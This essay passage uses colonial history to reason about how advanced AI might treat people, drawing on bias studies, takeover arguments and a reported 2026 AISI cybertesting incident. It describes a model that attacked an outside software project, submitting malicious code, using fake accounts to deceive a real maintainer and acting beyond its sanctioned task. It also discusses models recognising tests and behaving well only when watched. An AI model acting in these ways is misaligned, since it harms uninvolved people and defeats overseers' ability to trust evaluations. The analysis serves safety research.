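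There is some historical evidence for both answers. Remorse made the Athenians reconsider their order to kill the men of Mytilene, and Estorff's sense of honour saved prisoners from Shark Island. But decent officers rarely managed to stop the killing of Soviet prisoners, and many of the marines in Arkin's survey would have kept quiet about a murder. Because compassion is unreliable, a reliable rule may protect more people, as long as it covers them. Arkin wanted his robots to refuse unlawful orders, but somebody has to specify whom the law protects, and in 1904 European armies generally did not think it protected the Herero.

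### Why indifference could be enough

Arkin's robots would serve an army, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to study the risks of advanced AI, has long worried about systems that pursue their own goals. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that an AI need neither hate nor love you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

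His argument starts from the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power. People use some of these resources, and they might also switch the AI off or build a rival to it. So unless the AI's goals include human welfare, it gains by pushing people aside or killing them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

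In the small model, removing hatred leaves gain, concern and retaliation to determine whether the stronger side attacks. This helps the weaker side, because less concern is then enough to prevent an attack. But where retaliation is impossible and concern is zero, an indifferent agent attacks just as a hating one does. If an AI has no hatred and people can't retaliate, how it treats them depends on whether its concern for them is greater than what it would gain by harming them.

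That gain could be small. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that an AI with even slight concern for people might spare them because doing so would take so few of its resources. Yudkowsky answered in a 2024 essay that a superintelligence wouldn't leave the Earth its sunlight just because the Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. He compared this to a man with $170 billion, who doesn't give a stranger $77 just because it is an equally tiny part of his fortune. The two arguments are compatible. If sparing people takes very few resources, an AI needs very little concern for them to do it, but it still needs some.

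Most people begin with some sympathy for others, so a government that wants them to commit atrocities usually has to weaken it, for example by encouraging contempt. In Rai's experiment on harm for money, people were less willing to break a stranger's thumb when they knew a little about him. An agent that never had any sympathy would need no ideology to suppress it. The absence of dehumanizing language, which is a good sign in an army, would therefore mean little in such an agent. This inference comes from the history and the experiments, not from Yudkowsky's argument, which rests on goals and resources. Kitchener, who in Pakenham's words was "simply not interested" in the camps, is probably the nearest human example of such an agent, but he served a government that the British public could shame.

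### Group bias in language models

Today's AI systems learn from human writing, which contains both sympathy and contempt, so they may have picked up group contempt. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 language models by having them complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". In the models that could simply continue the text, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative one were 115 per cent higher for "they" than for "we". Human text from the web showed the same bias less strongly, at 68 per cent for positive sentences and 70 per cent for negative ones.

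Training changed these results a great deal. Models tuned to suit users' preferences tended to show less of both biases. When Hu and colleagues trained models on partisan Twitter posts, hostility to the other group rose sharply, but removing posts that praised "us" or attacked "them" before training prevented most of the rise. The test only measures how models write about human groups, however. A model that completes "They are" with an insult to Democrats is imitating a Republican, not showing hostility to humans in general.

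Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) came closer to that question in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. They divided 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups and asked them to share points. The agents favoured their own group. This bias disappeared when the researchers told them that the other group was human, but it could return when the agents were unsure whether that was true. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a norm of fairness towards humans, which they apply only when they believe they are dealing with humans. The stakes were only points in a game, so the experiment cannot show how strong the norm is when unfairness would bring a large gain.

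In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues found that models prefer text written by AI. They had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time. Laurito and colleagues warned that such systems could implicitly discriminate against humans if they make economic decisions.

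Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model favoured its own writing. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance, and the method would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points. The models apparently preferred the same style, with no detectable preference for their own writing. Many choices also depended on which description came first. The models Laurito and colleagues tested are now several generations old, so we can't assume that current ones have the same preference.

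None of this looks much like racial hatred. A shop assistant program that prefers AI-written advertisements could ruin a human copywriter without feeling any contempt for her. That harm is closer to what Yudkowsky worries about than to colonial racism.

### An attack on people outside the test

Better evidence about recent systems comes from a safety test that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the models access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters.

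Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods, which failed, partly because mistaken instructions ruled out the intended route. It then turned to a software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. He did not, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

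During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained what it did. They replayed the task in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code, and added to its notes up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 additions Mythos 5 still attacked in every run.

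But when they asked the model separately, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with an added section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested this way often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do real harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, probably because its training had favoured completing tasks, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect. It gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated but never for thinking he was real. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too.

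Deciding that a person is not real removes a reason for restraint, much as dehumanization does, but without any insult. This comparison goes beyond what the investigators say. It may also fit only some of the attacks, because the models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs, depending on the model. In the rest, they may have justified the attack to themselves in other ways.

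According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In Anthropic's own replays from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, but only 13 per cent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might hurt real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the edited record showed that the developers were real.

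The two sets of results may differ because AISI added its information when the model was about to submit the code, while Anthropic's most effective edit came earlier and put the possible harm into the model's own reasoning. If so, Mythos 5 has something that works like concern, but it has to enter the model's reasoning early to make much difference. An earlier Anthropic assessment also found that Mythos 5 sometimes took destructive actions for a user while its internal workings indicated that it was aware the actions were transgressive. These systems therefore seem able to know that an act is wrong and still do it, as people often do.

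Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. The GPT models come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
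| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better in this evaluation, and in Anthropic's replays newer models began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognized that they were being tested.

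The incident shows that a model can deceive real people and try to harm them for the sake of a task, with no sign that it despised them. It cannot show what an AI does to people who have no defence, because the developers could refuse the code. The experiments also covered only cybersecurity exercises, where attacking is part of the job.

### How writers on AI use colonial history

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, used colonial history to ask whether an AI could take over at all. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he pointed out that small expeditions had conquered or dominated far larger populations with only moderate advantages in weapons and experience. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. The invaders also exploited local divisions, and Cortés had many thousands of native allies. Kokotajlo concluded that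 an AI might not need overwhelming superiority to take power.

Disease was responsible for much of the conquistadors' success in the Americas, which weakens the comparison. But the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had no such help when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean. These precedents are evidence about whether a small force can win, not about how an AI would treat people afterwards. To predict an AI's behavior from the cruelty of the conquistadors, one needs a second argument, which depends on the evidence about contempt and weakness.

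The philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses more on how humans and AIs regard each other. In his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024), he warns people against treating AIs as enemies merely because they are alien. But he also tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska, loved them, and was eaten by one. The story shows that being gentle towards a different kind of mind doesn't guarantee gentleness in return. His essays are also a reminder that people have most of the power at present, so if AI systems have interests that matter, humans are the ones who could now behave like colonists.

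The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that humans and an AI with different goals are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma. People have reason to switch the AI off or retrain it before it turns on them, and the AI has reason to strike first. To remedy this, Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Both sides could then profit from trade year after year, and would lose that profit if they fought.

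We can add their idea to the small model by writing T for what the AI gains from trade each period, and supposing that an attack ends the trade from the next period on. As before, the gain from attacking comes in every period. An attacker therefore collects (g + h − m)/(1 − d) in all and loses d·(r·L + T)/(1 − d). Multiplying both by 1 − d gives the condition for restraint:

g + h − m ≤ d·(r·L + T).

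If an attack brought a gain of 3 in every period, with no hatred, no concern and no possible retaliation, trade worth 3.34 per period would be just enough to keep the peace when d is 0.9. If the attack brought that gain only once, 0.34 per period would be enough. Trade therefore answers the indifference argument without requiring the AI to care about anyone, but only while people have something to sell that is worth more to the AI than what it could take from them. Even if a far more capable AI still bought some human labour, the price might not cover the land and energy that people need to live.

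North American history suggests that such an arrangement can fail when power shifts. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued in *Raid or Trade?* (1994) that white Americans mostly bargained for Indian land while fighting was expensive for them, and fought much more often after the United States acquired a larger standing army. The German army also broke its agreement with the Nama once the Nama had handed over their weapons. Rights would give AIs a reason to keep the peace while people could still enforce contracts or offer good trade, but rights alone would not protect people who could do neither.

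### Where the comparison with conquest breaks down

Developers can shape the character of AI systems, which no conquered people could do with its conquerors. They train the systems on human writing and then reward helpful and honest behaviour, which may give the systems real concern for people. This is the best reason to think that colonial history is too gloomy a guide, but it is not decisive, because colonial officers had also grown up with human morality and many attended church. Mythos 5 could correctly describe an attack as harmful to someone and then carry it out.

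Conquerors usually needed the people they conquered. Leutwein wanted the Herero alive because the colony needed herders and labourers, and the British wanted workers from the black camps. AI systems still depend on people to build chips and run power stations, but advanced robots could end that dependence, and an AI would then have less reason than Leutwein had to keep people alive. On the other hand, settlers wanted the particular land their victims lived on, while an AI might find most of what it needs elsewhere, including in space.

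People in colonizing nations also disagreed with each other. Hobhouse could embarrass the British government over the camps because many voters cared about the white families in them. Thousands of copies of one AI system might all have the same concern for people or all lack it, so there might be no one like Hobhouse among them to object. Different companies' models may differ more, as the range from 0 to 60 per cent in AISI's scenarios suggests, but rivalry between AIs protects people only if some of the rivals have a reason to defend them. Sparta, for example, spared Athens partly because it wanted help against Thebes.

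The order of events is different too. Unlike the Herero, who could never retrain the German army, people can retrain AI now, though they may lose that power later. This gives them an opportunity that no colonized people had, but it also makes AI's behaviour in the meantime hard to interpret.

### Good conduct while people are in control

An AI that cares about people will behave well while they can retrain it, and so will an uncaring AI that understands that bad behaviour would lead its developers to change it. Suppose half of all possible systems care and always pass a safety test, while the other half do not care but still pass 95 per cent of the time. One pass raises the chance that a system cares from 50 per cent to 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 51 per cent. Twenty independent passes raise it to about 74 per cent. If the uncaring systems recognize every test and therefore always pass, the chance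 stays at 50 per cent however many tests a system passes.

AI systems often recognize tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while Anthropic's newer and better-behaved models did so much more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness affecting the model's choices in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. UK AISI has also warned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its tests could miss.

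A model may also behave well because it is not yet able to behave badly. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in the 100 scenarios, but it gave practical obstacles as its main reason. The rate was 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think increasing capability may partly explain this rise. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, however, because the model usually said the results it was getting were fabricated. Schlieffen likewise objected to Trotha's plan because the army lacked the means to carry it out, so his objection was not evidence of concern for the Herero.

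Unlike the threat of punishment, however, which leaves a soldier's values unchanged, retraining may change an AI's values. Some of the German officers who protected Western Jewish prisoners had learned their standards before Hitler came to power, and because of those standards they continued to protect French prisoners after France could no longer retaliate. An AI might similarly keep its learned concern for people after they had lost the power to correct it. Developers would need to know that they had taught it concern and not just how to pass tests, and they cannot find this out by giving it more of the same tests.
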